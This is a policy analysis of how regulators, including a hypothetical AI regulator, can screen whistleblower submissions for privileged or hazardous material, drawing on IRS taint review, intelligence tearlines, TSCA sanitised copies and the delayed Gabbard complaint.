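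Having the privilege holder review the files is the best way to identify privileged material, but it is usually the worst option for the whistleblower. The company can tell that a plain-looking email summarises legal advice, and it can explain why. But if the regulator sends the company copies of 400 files, the company can check its access records to see who opened that combination. Removing the engineer's name from the copies would not prevent this.

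For most whistleblower reports, a dedicated unit looks like the best first reviewer. It can act quickly, limit the number of readers and become familiar with the problems in insiders' files. Its main weakness is a lack of independence. The regulator can reduce this by giving the unit a separate supervisor, as in the Optima case, and by barring its members from later work on the investigation. Disputed privilege claims should also go to someone outside the agency.

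Ordinary agency staff would be an acceptable substitute in a small office that receives few reports, provided they had written instructions and a privilege lawyer to consult. They should not include anyone who regularly deals with the company, because that person is the most likely to recognise the engineer's writing or accidentally mention her report.

### When the company cannot be told

If contacting the company would expose the engineer, the holder cannot review the material first, and a hearing with both sides present is impossible for now. The regulator still has several options, and it can combine them.

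A dedicated unit could release only what is plainly unprivileged, such as the table of test results, and hold back anything that might be legal advice, without trying to settle hard questions alone. This resembles the modified Baltimore protocol, except that in Baltimore the firm could object to the release of any document, including one the team thought harmless. The regulator should therefore have a second reviewer check the documents the first has cleared, to make up for some of the missing scrutiny.

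If the case team has a strong need for the memo, the regulator could ask a judge to examine it in private, under seal, where the law gives the court that power. A regulator with no warrant and no lawsuit may first need a statute that lets it apply. Courts dislike hearing from only one side, as King emphasised, so the judge could appoint an independent lawyer to argue for the absent company.

If the regulator relied on the crime-fraud exception, it would have to justify the request. According to Boggs, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *United States v. Zolin* requires enough facts to support a reasonable, good-faith belief that the judge's inspection may reveal evidence that the exception applies. The inspection does not destroy the privilege. In the engineer's case, the table alone would not be enough, because it does not suggest that the directors used the lawyer's help to deceive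 people.

One option is to postpone notice and set a date for it. The Justice Department already does this when it obtains a journalist's records from a third party, such as a phone company. It normally requires advance notice, but the Attorney General can delay notice that would seriously threaten the investigation or national security, or put someone in imminent danger. Prosecutors must then notify the journalist within 45 days of receiving the records. The Attorney General can allow another 45 days, and longer only in narrow circumstances.

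An AI regulator could adopt a similar timetable for privileged documents, with a senior official outside the case team approving each delay. A fixed limit of 90 days might be too short, because the risk to the engineer may last as long as she works at the company. The rule could instead require a new decision every 45 days and bar the case team from using a disputed document until the company has had a chance to object. That would protect both the engineer and the privilege, although the investigators might wait a long time for the memo.

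**A regulator could get the facts from the company in the ordinary way.** If it has the power to demand records, it could ask for all the company's chemical weapons test results over a certain period. The company's lawyers would review the documents before sending them, as they would for any official request, and the company need not learn that an insider had written first. The request should be broad enough not to match the engineer's folder file by file. Investigators who have not seen the memo should write the request, using the cleared table and the company's public statements, without help from anyone on the filter team who has read the memo.

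## Sorting the documents: the IRS taint review step by step

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a procedure called a taint review for documents that insiders volunteer, whereas prosecutors wrote their filter rules for searches. An expert in the tax issue and a government lawyer act as the filter team, and the examiners, who audit taxpayers, are the case team. The main instructions are in the IRS's *General Operating Division Guidance for Working Whistleblower Claims* (2023), and those for the agency's lawyers are in its *Whistleblower Taint Review Procedures* (2019).

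### From Form 211 to the expert

A whistleblower applies for an award by signing Form 211 under penalty of perjury and sending it to the IRS Whistleblower Office. She can now do this on a phone, and the IRS (2026) says submission rates have reached "unprecedented levels". In *Additional important considerations when submitting a whistleblower claim*, the IRS asks her to explain why she believes a document that looks privileged is not, or why she believes the holder has waived the privilege. Her explanation gives the reviewers facts they might not find in the document, such as who else was at a meeting.

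The Whistleblower Office checks the form and sends the claim to the IRS division that deals with that kind of taxpayer. A classifier there decides whether the claim deserves further work, based on whether the allegation has any basis, whether enough tax is at stake and whether the IRS still has time to collect it. The classifier cannot reject a claim merely on suspicion that the IRS already knows about the problem, since only the examiners can tell.

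The classifier first reads the form and its attachments, so he may read a lawyer's memo before anyone has checked it for privilege. Under the IRS's *Guidance for SB/SE Campus Classifiers for Classifying Whistleblower Claims* (2023), which covers small businesses and the self-employed, another employee may already have looked at the attachments in a "First Read". To limit the harm from this exposure, the IRS bars the classifier from examining the taxpayer later.

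All claims that might qualify for the main award programme, which requires more than $2 million in dispute, go to a subject matter expert. Smaller claims generally go to the expert only if the classifier thinks an interview would help or suspects some of the information is tainted. A privileged memo in a small claim can therefore reach an examiner without a taint review if the classifier doesn't recognise it as privileged.

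### The interview

The expert normally interviews the whistleblower in what the IRS calls a debriefing. He may skip it if, for example, the claim rests entirely on public information or the time limit for collecting the tax has expired, but he must record his reason. The interview can settle questions the document leaves open, such as how she got it and whether the lawyer was giving legal or business advice.

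The IRS requires the expert to involve a lawyer from its Office of Chief Counsel when the whistleblower is a current employee of the taxpayer, when the whistleblower represents or has represented the taxpayer before the IRS, or when the expert sees a possible privilege problem. The lawyer can join by phone.

The expert starts with a checklist. He tells the whistleblower that her help is voluntary and that she is not acting for the government. If he asks about something she doesn't know, she should not take the question as a request to find out.

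He should also encourage the whistleblower to hand over everything she has and warn her that the IRS may be unable to pursue information she provides later. This keeps the IRS from going back to her repeatedly, but it also encourages her to send too much.

### Why the IRS avoids asking for more

If the IRS asks an insider to fetch more files, she may count as its agent, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches could then apply. The IRS therefore requires its staff to act as a "passive recipient" in all cases.

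Staff may still contact a current employee to clarify something she has already sent, although the IRS decides this case by case. If she sends more documents, the IRS should consult the lawyer who coordinates taint reviews for that division, and that lawyer must consult a specialist branch of the Chief Counsel's office.

It can be hard to tell a clarification from a request. An expert who asks a whistleblower what a spreadsheet column means is seeking clarification. But if she can answer only by logging in to the company's accounts, the question may lead her to start a new search. The checklist's warning about unanswered questions helps prevent this.

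The rule is stricter for a current representative, such as an outside accountant handling the taxpayer's audit. The IRS will not use anything she provides about that taxpayer, even a ledger with no legal advice in it. The IRS also stops dealing with her as the taxpayer's representative.

When the IRS excludes an accountant who has reported her client, it does not tell the client why and leaves her to explain. The IRS stays silent to protect her, but the client may well guess why she can suddenly no longer speak to the agency. An employee who reports her company faces a milder version of this problem. The IRS can use her information, but it will not deal with her as the company's representative in an audit that is already open or one that follows her report.

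### Release, redact, withhold or refer

The expert identifies documents that might be privileged, and a taint review attorney decides whether they are. This attorney is a Chief Counsel lawyer who has no part in the investigation and will not handle the case if it goes to court. The attorney should also look for problems the expert did not notice.

If she finds any, she writes advice that describes them and identifies the privileged material. The expert separates that material and returns it to the Whistleblower Office. The advice must go back too, because it may describe the contents of the privileged documents.

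The instructions amount to four choices: release a document to the examiners, redact it, withhold it, or refer it to a lawyer first.

| Material | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Communications with a lawyer, tax adviser or spouse | Taint review attorney | Refer, then withhold if privileged |
| Work product | Taint review attorney | Refer, then withhold if protected |
| A document that is only partly privileged | Attorney identifies the privileged parts; expert removes them | Refer, redact, then usually release the rest |
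| Anything from the taxpayer's current representative | A fixed rule; the expert must tell counsel at once | Withhold |
| Possibly illegally obtained material | Expert, with advice from the attorney | Refer, then release or withhold according to the legal risk |
| Further material from a current employee | Attorney, after consulting the specialist branch | Refer before using it |
| Other relevant material | Expert | Release |

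The tax adviser's privilege is narrower than a lawyer's. It applies only in non-criminal tax matters and does not cover written communications that promote tax shelters. The privilege for confidential messages between spouses continues after a divorce.

The IRS is less clear about how to handle doubtful documents. It says counsel determines whether a document is privileged or whether there is "insufficient evidence to confirm that there is no privilege". It requires staff to return privileged documents but does not say in the same instruction what to do with doubtful ones. Withholding them would be cautious but could keep good evidence from the examiners.

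The IRS's *Whistleblower Claims in Field Collection* (2026), a guide for staff who collect unpaid tax, requires the expert to decline a claim if every part of it is tainted. If only part is tainted, the expert sends on the rest. An SEC rule excludes most privileged information from awards, but the IRS only warns whistleblowers that they will not be paid for information it does not use.

In that branch of the IRS, the expert records each step in a restricted database. These steps include the interview or the reason for skipping it, counsel's review and the transfer to the field. For withheld documents, the attorney's written advice also shows what she removed and why. If she finds no problem, she only has to tell the expert so. The IRS may therefore have a fuller record of the documents it withheld than of those it released, which would make a wrongly released document harder to trace.

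### Five documents from a tax manager

Suppose a tax manager at the engineer's AI company believes the company sold its training method to an Irish subsidiary for a tenth of its value to move taxable profits abroad. More than $2 million is in dispute, so her claim goes to an expert. The expert must involve counsel because she still works for the company, though she does not represent it before the IRS. She attaches five files to her claim.

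1. **A ledger of payments from the subsidiary.** She keeps it as part of her job, and it records facts. The expert releases it.
2. **An email thread.** The finance director asks the company's tax lawyer whether the price would survive an audit. The lawyer answers, and the director then tells the accounts team to process the payment on Friday. The attorney would probably find that the question and answer are privileged, and the expert would remove them and release the payment instruction. He should check that the instruction does not repeat the advice.
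3. **A valuation by an outside economist.** The company commissioned it because it expected a dispute with the IRS. The main guidance treats such a valuation as potential work product, whoever prepared it, but the lawyers' guidance refers to material prepared "by or for an attorney". The attorney would have to find out who hired the economist. If it was the company's lawyer, the valuation meets both definitions and she should withhold it.
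4. **A bank statement.** The tax manager downloaded it with a colleague's password, so she may have broken the law. No one at the IRS asked her to do it, so the Fourth Amendment is probably not the obstacle. The guidance gives no automatic answer, and the attorney has to judge whether using the statement would put the case at risk.
5. **A technical file on the training method.** The tax manager received it for her work on the sale. It contains no legal advice, and the examiners may need it to judge what the method was worth. The expert could release the whole file, although it is one of the company's most valuable secrets and five pages might be enough.

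The ledger covers only 2024, and the expert would like to see the 2025 ledger too. He can ask for it if she already has a copy, because the IRS encourages whistleblowers to hand over everything they have. He should not ask her to get a copy from the office.

### What the examiners may do with the cleared file

An examiner who wants to ask the tax manager about the ledger cannot contact her. He has to send his question to the expert, who can interview her again and pass on the answer.

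The examiner must also corroborate the whistleblower's allegations with evidence he develops himself, and any tax bill must be based on that evidence. He keeps her documents in a separate file. According to the IRS, he should write only something like "Worked on gathering information for the development of" the issue in his ordinary activity log.

Staff who collect unpaid tax may accept a whistleblower's information only from the Whistleblower Office or the expert. If someone else sends it to them, the IRS tells them not to read it and to contact the expert immediately. Chief Counsel lawyers must also stop reading if, while giving other advice, they come across material that looks tainted.

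### Complaints from taxpayers' lawyers

Keeping two files protects the tax manager, but it also means the company can read the audit file without learning that the IRS has its lawyer's emails. The National Law Review's *Privileged Materials Provided Without Taxpayers’ Consent Should Not Waive Privilege* (2016) objects that a taxpayer cannot assert privilege over documents it does not know the IRS has. It argues that the IRS should notify the taxpayer immediately and let it claim privilege. It calls the IRS's practice of reading the documents and deciding for itself contrary to the normal way of settling privilege.

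The article responds to Drita Tonuzi, a senior IRS lawyer, who had said the agency would review such documents and redact confidential information before examiners saw them. It questions whether even this review is proper, because lawyers who receive plainly privileged documents may have a duty to return them unread. It suggests that taxpayers ask at the start of an audit for a list of everything the IRS has received from third parties. The IRS might refuse, but the request could help preserve a later claim of privilege.

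A taxpayer is unlikely to get such a list, because IRS staff may neither confirm nor deny that a whistleblower exists, and immediate notice could expose the tax manager. But the objection to a one-sided decision still holds, because the IRS's instructions do not provide for sending doubtful documents to anyone outside the agency.

### Complaints from whistleblowers' advocates

The National Whistleblower Center's *Tax Whistleblower Program* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group to the Trump administration, complains that the examiners never talk to the whistleblower. It says the SEC's investigators work much more closely with their sources. Someone who has spent years in a company or industry cannot put all she knows into her first submission, and the examiners miss the rest.

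Section 6103(n) of the tax code allows the IRS to work more closely with a whistleblower by signing a contract that lets it show her confidential tax information and use her as an adviser. The National Whistleblower Center says the IRS has never signed one. The IRS warns its staff that a contract with a current employee could make her look like the government's agent, and that a contract with someone who has access to privileged information could endanger the case. Senior executives must approve each contract, and the whistleblower must let the IRS inspect the place where she will keep the information.

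The complaint about examiners is fair, but the taint review is only part of the cause. Tax information is confidential, so an examiner who asks the tax manager a detailed question could unlawfully reveal something about the company's taxes. Abolishing the taint review would not remove that risk. The IRS could make more use of its existing channel, for example by having the expert conduct a second interview with questions the examiner has written.

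The National Whistleblower Center also accuses the IRS of rejecting valuable insiders by stretching the term "taxpayer representative". The Center would limit the term to people named in the taxpayer's power of attorney. The IRS openly uses a wider test that generally covers anyone who takes part in meetings with the agency on the taxpayer's behalf. Under that test, the tax manager could lose her chance to report by sitting in on one meeting about an open audit.

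### Published delays and rejections

The IRS aims to classify a claim within 90 days and complete the expert's review within another 90. Counsel has 45 days to give an opinion, normally within the expert's 90. A claim that meets every target could take about six months to reach an examiner. The 90-day targets date from a 2012 memo, which the Journal of Accountancy reported as an interim measure while the IRS reviewed its procedures.

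Published figures do not show how often the IRS meets the expert's target. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2011 that some divisions had no time limit for the expert's review and that the IRS lacked complete data on how long each step took. The GAO reports that the Whistleblower Office responded to one of its recommendations by beginning to send divisions a list of claims that had been with an expert for more than 90 days.

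According to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the office processed new submissions in an average of 14 days. At the end of that year it had 31,852 open claims, of which 6,017 were with experts or examiners. The report does not separate the claims with experts from those with examiners, so the figures cannot show how much of the delay comes from the taint review.

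Advocates often cite a much longer delay. Whistleblower Network News puts the average time to process an award claim at more than 10 years. That time includes the audit, any appeals and collecting the tax, so most of it probably has little to do with screening.

The IRS closed 13,221 claims in the 2024 fiscal year:

| Reason for closing | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issue the IRS could act on | 9,651 | 73% |
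| Issue too small to justify action | 1,451 | 11% |
| Award paid | 700 | 5% |
| Too little time left to assess the tax | 613 | 5% |
| Referred for action, but the field did not start it | 230 | 2% |
| All other reasons | 576 | 4% |

None of the IRS Whistleblower Office's reasons for declining a claim covers taint or privilege. If an expert declines a claim because all of it is tainted, the IRS must count it under another reason. The public cannot tell how many claims the taint review stops, or how many go ahead without some of their documents.

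### What would work for technical secrets

An AI regulator could adopt the IRS's division of work. A subject specialist reads the file first, a separate lawyer decides what is privileged, and the investigators see only what those two have cleared. The investigators can still question the whistleblower through the specialist. The regulator should not copy the IRS's financial threshold for sending a claim to the specialist, because the amount of money in dispute is a poor guide to whether a file is dangerous.

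The categories are a poor fit for screening dangerous information because they depend on who wrote a document, for whom, and how the whistleblower got it. The engineer's transcripts about the nerve agent contain no legal advice, and she had access to them at work, so a taint review could release them to every examiner on the case. If she had used a colleague's password to copy the harmless table of test results, the table would go to a lawyer and might never reach the examiners.

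Withholding the transcripts would not work either. When the IRS withholds a privileged memo, it stops using the contents. A regulator that did the same with the transcripts would lose its best evidence of what the model can do.

The IRS's storage rules could make matters worse by creating more copies of a dangerous transcript. The IRS requires tax collection staff to convert whistleblowers' paper documents to electronic form, and its experts upload them to the central database, which makes a tax ledger easier to track.

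Trade secrets could leak through the award process. The IRS Whistleblower Office reports that a 2022 Tax Court decision lets some whistleblowers who challenge an award see much more of the taxpayer's file than before. Tax law does not forbid them from passing on what they learn. The court typically restricts how they may use the information, but only if someone asks it to. If the tax manager had since joined a rival AI company, she might see technical details that her former employer gave the IRS during the audit. An AI regulator that pays awards would need a confidentiality duty that applies to whistleblowers automatically.

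The rule on passive receipt would apply to a US AI regulator, since the Fourth Amendment binds government agencies generally, but technical evidence makes the rule harder to follow. A specialist may doubt the engineer's table and want to know whether the result holds with different settings. Asking which settings she used is a clarification, but asking her to rerun the test on her employer's computers would be a request for new evidence, which the regulator should direct to the company.

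## Passing on the concern without the protected content

After reviewers have sorted a submission, the people who can act on the danger may still not be allowed to see the best evidence of it. Someone then has to write a sanitised account, which states the concern and its basis without the protected content. Intelligence agencies and chemical companies already write such documents. Investigators can also look for an independent source, which is a lawful route to the same facts that does not depend on the protected material.

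### What a sanitised account has to keep

A reader who will never see the original needs to know the allegation, its basis, how urgent it is and what would confirm it. A specialist could summarize the engineer's transcripts without revealing any step in making the nerve agent. The summary could say that the model gave usable help with making one, that the engineer has read the test records himself, that the model is already on sale, and that the company's test logs would settle whether the allegation is true.

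The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) contains summaries that show how much of a concern a writer can pass on without the protected content. In one, a defence contractor allegedly used Top Secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence". The summary names no company or programme, but a reader can still tell what the contractor allegedly did. In another, the inspector general gives five reasons for rejecting a claim that an official ordered spying on Americans, including that no spying took place and that witnesses contradicted the complainant. Elsewhere, the inspector general discloses only that the office will inspect "a sensitive IC program", which may be all the public can be told but is too little for anyone to act on.

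The reader of even a good summary cannot compare it with the source, so she won't notice if the writer misunderstood a table or left out a doubt. The summary should therefore state what kind of material is missing, roughly how much, and who can answer questions about it.

### Tearlines

A tearline is a part of an intelligence report that gives the report's substance without revealing sensitive sources, methods or operations. The name comes from the line where a reader could tear off the lower part of the page and pass it on. Under Intelligence Community Directive 209, issued in 2012, US intelligence agencies are to write tearlines for the broadest readership that secrecy rules allow.

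Suppose an agency taps a smuggler's phone and hears that explosives will reach Baltimore on Thursday in a refrigerated container. The full report identifies the phone and explains how the agency tapped it. To write the tearline, the author:

1. works out what customs officers need to know to find the container;
2. writes that in fresh sentences, leaving out the phone and the tap;
3. checks that the facts and judgements still match the full report;
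4. gives the tearline its own, lower classification and has it approved for release.

The warning might read: "Explosives may arrive at the port of Baltimore this week in a refrigerated container." The author changed "Thursday" to "this week" because the smuggler may have told only one person the day. Customs officers can search, but they can't tell whether the warning came from a phone tap or a rumour. Adding how confident the agency is would help them decide how many containers to open.

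A tearline should make sense on its own. The Intelligence Community Inspector General used to publish an unclassified report and put whatever it had to leave out into a classified annex. Since the second half of the 2025 fiscal year, the office has written two complete reports, so that a reader of either one doesn't need the other. A whistleblower's concern should be written up the same way, because a heavily redacted page may protect the secret without telling the reader what is wrong.

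The agency that owns the secret normally writes the tearline. If the whistleblower has accused that agency, its staff could remove the misconduct along with the source, so the inspector general should write the tearline or check it against the original.

Drafts need control too. Christopher Fox, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, told the House Intelligence Committee about a draft memo from October 2025 (Fox, 2026, *Statement for the Record*). Staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had received allegations of a crime by someone at another intelligence agency, and they shared an unsigned, classified draft with that agency's leaders as a courtesy. The draft spread to at least three other government bodies and then to the press. The accused person's agency responded by investigating the ODNI staff who had handled the allegations.

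### A sanitised copy beside the confidential one

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main US law on industrial chemicals. A company that files confidential information with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Act must also supply a sanitised copy for the public.

1. The company marks what it considers confidential when it files, and generally has to justify the claim.
2. It removes those passages from the second copy. If it removes a chemical's exact name, it must substitute a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as it can without giving away the secret.
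3. The EPA reviews most claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, normally within 90 days.
4. If the EPA rejects a claim, the company generally has 30 days to go to court before the EPA releases the information.

Suppose a paint maker learns that a new solvent damages rats' livers. TSCA requires the company to report this evidence of substantial risk. It submits a confidential copy with the solvent's exact name and the paint's recipe, and a sanitised copy with the name replaced by "a halogenated ether" and a description of what happened to the rats. The company generally can't remove those results from the sanitised copy, because TSCA gives health and safety studies much less protection than other business information.

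A vague generic name can make the sanitised copy almost useless. A factory doctor who reads that some halogenated ether is toxic can't tell whether her patients work with it. In 2010 the EPA announced that it would generally reject claims to hide a chemical's identity in these risk reports if the chemical was already on the public part of its inventory.

The body that receives a whistleblower's submission has to prepare the sanitised copy itself, since the company may not know the submission exists. The body could still borrow TSCA's rule on health studies and keep a test result that shows a danger in the account, even if the test method is a trade secret. It could also file the full and sanitised copies under one reference number and mark each gap, so that a reader with the right access can find a missing passage quickly.

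### Getting the facts from an independent source

Sometimes investigators can leave the submission in quarantine and collect the facts themselves, as the nuclear inspector did when she tested the alarm on the door. The Intelligence Community Inspector General describes a similar case, in which someone contacted the hotline about the ODNI office that plans how the agency would keep working through an emergency. Inspectors examined the office ahead of the President's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, and managers fixed several problems before the speech. The managers acted on the inspectors' findings, so the inspectors didn't need to pass on the tip. Seven of the inspection's nine recommendations appear only in the classified report.

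If the submission contains privileged material, investigators must also be able to prove that their evidence came from somewhere else. Only people who have not read that material should write the request for records, as with the request for the AI company's test results. Before drafting the request, the case team records what the filter team has told it and when. When the requested records arrive, the case team files them separately from the whistleblower's documents.

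*Murray v. United States* (1988) shows why the origin of the request matters. Federal agents illegally entered a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, and then obtained a warrant without telling the judge about the entry. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the warrant was a genuinely independent source. It would not be if the agents had sought it because of what they saw. A volunteered folder usually involves no illegal search, and courts have separate rules for privilege, but a company could similarly argue that the folder's protected content prompted the request.

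Suppose an employee of the paint maker sends the EPA a note about the rats and a company lawyer's memo about the study. If an investigator reads only the note and demands all animal studies of the solvent, the company has little basis to object. But if the filter team's lawyer suggests asking for "the March liver study", a phrase she found in the memo, the company can argue that its lawyer's memo led the EPA to the evidence.

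This route requires the power to inspect or demand records, and the facts must exist outside the submission. If the employee's main evidence is something a manager said to her alone, the manager may be the only other source. A request also gives the company time to alter or lose its records, so urgent cases may need an unannounced inspection.

### How detail can still reveal the whistleblower

A first draft of the engineer's account might read:

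> On 14 March, the engineer who reran the nerve agent test found that the model still gave usable help. At their weekly meeting, her manager told her to leave the result out of the directors' slides.

This contains no recipe, trade secret or legal advice, but the company would know at once who had reported it. Only one engineer reran the test that day, and only two people were at the meeting. A safer version would be:

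> Company tests showed that the model gave usable help with making a nerve agent, and the directors may not have received all the results. A specialist has examined a table of the results. The model is on sale. The company's test records and the directors' papers would confirm or disprove the concern.

The second version is weaker because it drops the manager's instruction, which may be the most serious misconduct. Investigators would have to find it again by interviewing several people who worked on the slides.

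In its published summaries, the Intelligence Community Inspector General writes "his/her" to hide a complainant's sex. But one summary describes an employee whose office refused to reimburse the cost of an academic programme, over $80,000, after a supervisor had approved it. Colleagues could probably identify that person, and the public would have learned almost as much from "an expensive course". Where receiving bodies can reach the whistleblower safely, they should ask her to check the account before they pass it on, because she knows who else knew each fact.

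### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, took more than eight months to reach Congress. An intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, both for political purposes.

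CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that the NSA had intercepted a call in which two foreign nationals discussed a person close to President Trump. Analysts could not tell whether it was gossip or deliberate misinformation. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, said the complaint alleges that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the classified details only to her.

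Whistleblower Aid (2026), the non-profit representing the employee, described the events in a letter to Gabbard's general counsel. By its account, the employee filed a one-page complaint in mid-April 2025. Because the employee did not know who would read it, the complaint left out compartmented information, which is restricted to a short list of cleared people. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence and explained how to submit it, and the employee completed the filing on 21 May.

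On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. The employee could still go to Congress, but under ODNI's published procedure first needed security instructions from the Director. The employee asked for them on 6 June, and Johnson's office forwarded the request that day and repeated it at least monthly.

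On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. Whistleblower Aid complains that nobody told the employee about this finding until February 2026. Its lawyers wrote to Gabbard on 21 November and again received no instructions.

**The inspector general's reasons.** Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, replaced Johnson in October. He wrote that he learned of the case the day after he was sworn in and gave it priority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* describes the reasons for the delay in Fox's letter to Congress of 2 February 2026. Set against the calendar, they account for the 238 days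 after the employee's request roughly as follows:

| Period | Days | Reasons in Fox's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June to 1 October 2025 | 117 | Complex classification; lawyers in Gabbard's office lacked clearance to read the complaint |
| 1 October to 13 November | 43 | Government shutdown; changes of leadership |
| 13 November to 4 December | 21 | Gabbard's new general counsel, Jack Dever, could not read the complaint until 1 December |
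| 4 December to 30 January 2026 | 57 | White House lawyers considered claiming executive privilege |

Executive privilege is the President's power to withhold some information, especially advisers' confidential discussions, from Congress and the courts. The shutdown began almost four months after the request and accounts for less than a fifth of the delay. The lack of a secure method also explains little of it. Fox wrote that his office had handled a complaint in 2020 that needed hand delivery, and that the agency behind the intelligence report already had rules for briefing congressional leaders on such material.

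On 2 February the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence, and Fox hand-carried it to Congress that evening. Some members of the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on the intelligence committees, read it and gave it back. Fox's letter dates Gabbard's approval to 30 January, while the Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard whistleblower hits her with ultimatum over secret complaint* dates it to 2 February. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, dates the lawmakers' access to 3 February. Several accounts can be partly right, because lawmakers read the complaint on different days, according to the Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026).

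Gabbard called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie". In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said the inspector general had to keep the complaint in a safe because the employee had included highly sensitive information instead of just referring to the intelligence. She also said that nobody had told her before 4 December that she still needed to give instructions, and that she first saw the complaint in late January.

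Whistleblower Aid replies that the original page contained no compartmented information and that investigators asked for the rest. If so, the inspector general's office had a less sensitive version from April and could have used it to prepare a sanitised account. Gabbard's advice to refer to secret reporting without repeating it is still sensible, and the employee apparently did that at first.

Gabbard said, correctly, that neither inspector general had found the complaint credible, but Johnson never decided the second allegation either way. Fox wrote that he would probably not have classed the matter as an urgent concern, which is a different question from whether the allegations were true. He relied partly on his office having closed the case in June 2025 and investigated no further. That is weak evidence, since an office can stop work on a serious complaint.

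Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) reports that the lawmakers received a heavily redacted copy of the complaint. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees called the complaint not credible, but Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the redactions prevented him from judging. The copy included the allegations but apparently omitted too much of the basis for them.

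Fox's public summary also obscured who was accused of failing to report a crime, identifying them only as the lawyers of "the responsible IC element". The Associated Press reported that this meant Gabbard's own general counsel's office. If so, the office accused in the second allegation was also handling the employee's request for instructions.

The showing to the Gang of Eight did not give the employee the meeting they wanted with the full intelligence committees. Whistleblower Aid (2026) wrote to the committees on 9 February that its lawyers had planned to offer an unclassified briefing that day but were still seeking instructions. Dever argued that the law set no deadline for giving those instructions and that his office had already met its duty to notify Congress.

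On 24 February, Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote to Gabbard that the employee still had no instructions. They added that her office had refused to show them the intelligence report because of "the assertion of executive privilege", and asked who had asserted it, when and on what basis (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Press reports had by then named the person in the intercepted call as Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law, but the two lawmakers could not confirm this from their redacted copy.

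In April, Gabbard asked the Justice Department to investigate the 2019 whistleblower and the inspector general who had handled the complaint, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. Himes warned that the referrals would discourage others from going to Congress. Gabbard had lost her post by the end of July, according to *tulsi gabbard*, a Techdirt commentary by Cushing and Masnick (2026).

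### Who may hold up a complaint, and for how long

If Johnson had found the complaint credible, Gabbard would have had seven days to forward it. Because Johnson could not decide, it was handled as a complaint that did not appear credible, and Gabbard, as Director, had no deadline for giving instructions. The allegation, which nobody had been able to check, therefore waited months longer than a credible one should have.

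A whistleblower lawyer who has represented Edward Snowden argued in Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard’s conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026) that Gabbard and her general counsel should have taken no part in the matter because both were subjects of the complaint. Gabbard's defence is that she did not know about the request and that such sensitive intelligence needed careful handling. Even if both are true, another official could have given the instructions. The law should name that substitute in advance and exclude anyone who reports to the accused.

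Even when the decision-maker is replaced, the accused may still control the evidence. The Intelligence Community Inspector General often has to get records through units "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of its inquiries. Fox describes a complaint he received in January 2026 about another agency's investigation of ODNI staff. That agency's inspector general told Fox's investigators that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had started its own review eight days earlier. On the 14th day, Fox had to decide without being confident that he had the evidence he needed.

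Fox wants Congress to give his office law enforcement powers, so he has a reason to emphasise obstruction. But Johnson had similar trouble with the deadline. She made her first finding exactly 14 days after the employee completed the complaint, and new evidence changed it five days later.

An AI regulator could avoid forcing such a guess by setting its deadline for sending the sanitised account. Within two days, it would tell an outside oversight body, such as a legislative committee, that a complaint exists. Within 14 days, it would send that body the account and say what remained unchecked, even if it was still unsure whether the allegation was credible. An official who wanted to hold back a passage would have to identify it, sign the objection and give a reason. After another seven days, the regulator would send the account without the disputed passage unless a judge or the oversight body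 had decided otherwise.

Automatic release could do harm if a busy reviewer missed the deadline, so it should never apply to the engineer's transcripts or other hazardous originals. An official could also object to so many passages that nothing useful remained. To prevent this, the regulator should need outside approval before removing the allegation, its basis, its urgency or the means of confirming it.

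Outside review of every such dispute would probably be manageable. Fox counted 52 urgent-concern complaints to his office over five fiscal years, about ten a year, and only some would involve an objection.

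## Measuring screening errors and repairing a breach

A filter team can mistakenly release protected material, for example by clearing the engineer's notes of her interview with the company's lawyers because the notes don't name a lawyer. It can also mistakenly withhold usable evidence, such as the table of test results, because someone once emailed it to a lawyer. The second mistake is less likely to prompt a complaint, because the case team doesn't know the evidence exists.

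Researchers measure screening errors by recall, the share of protected documents that a screen catches, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually protected. A screen with low recall lets protected documents through, and one with low precision holds back usable evidence.

### A screen of 10,000 documents

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 documents, of which 300 are protected. Its screen catches 90 percent of the protected documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,700.

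| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Usable | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

Only 36 percent of the held documents are protected. The screen wrongly flags just 5 percent of usable documents, but there are so many usable documents that these errors account for most of the flags. A reviewer could easily discover this by rereading 100 randomly chosen held documents, because about 64 of them should have gone to the case team.

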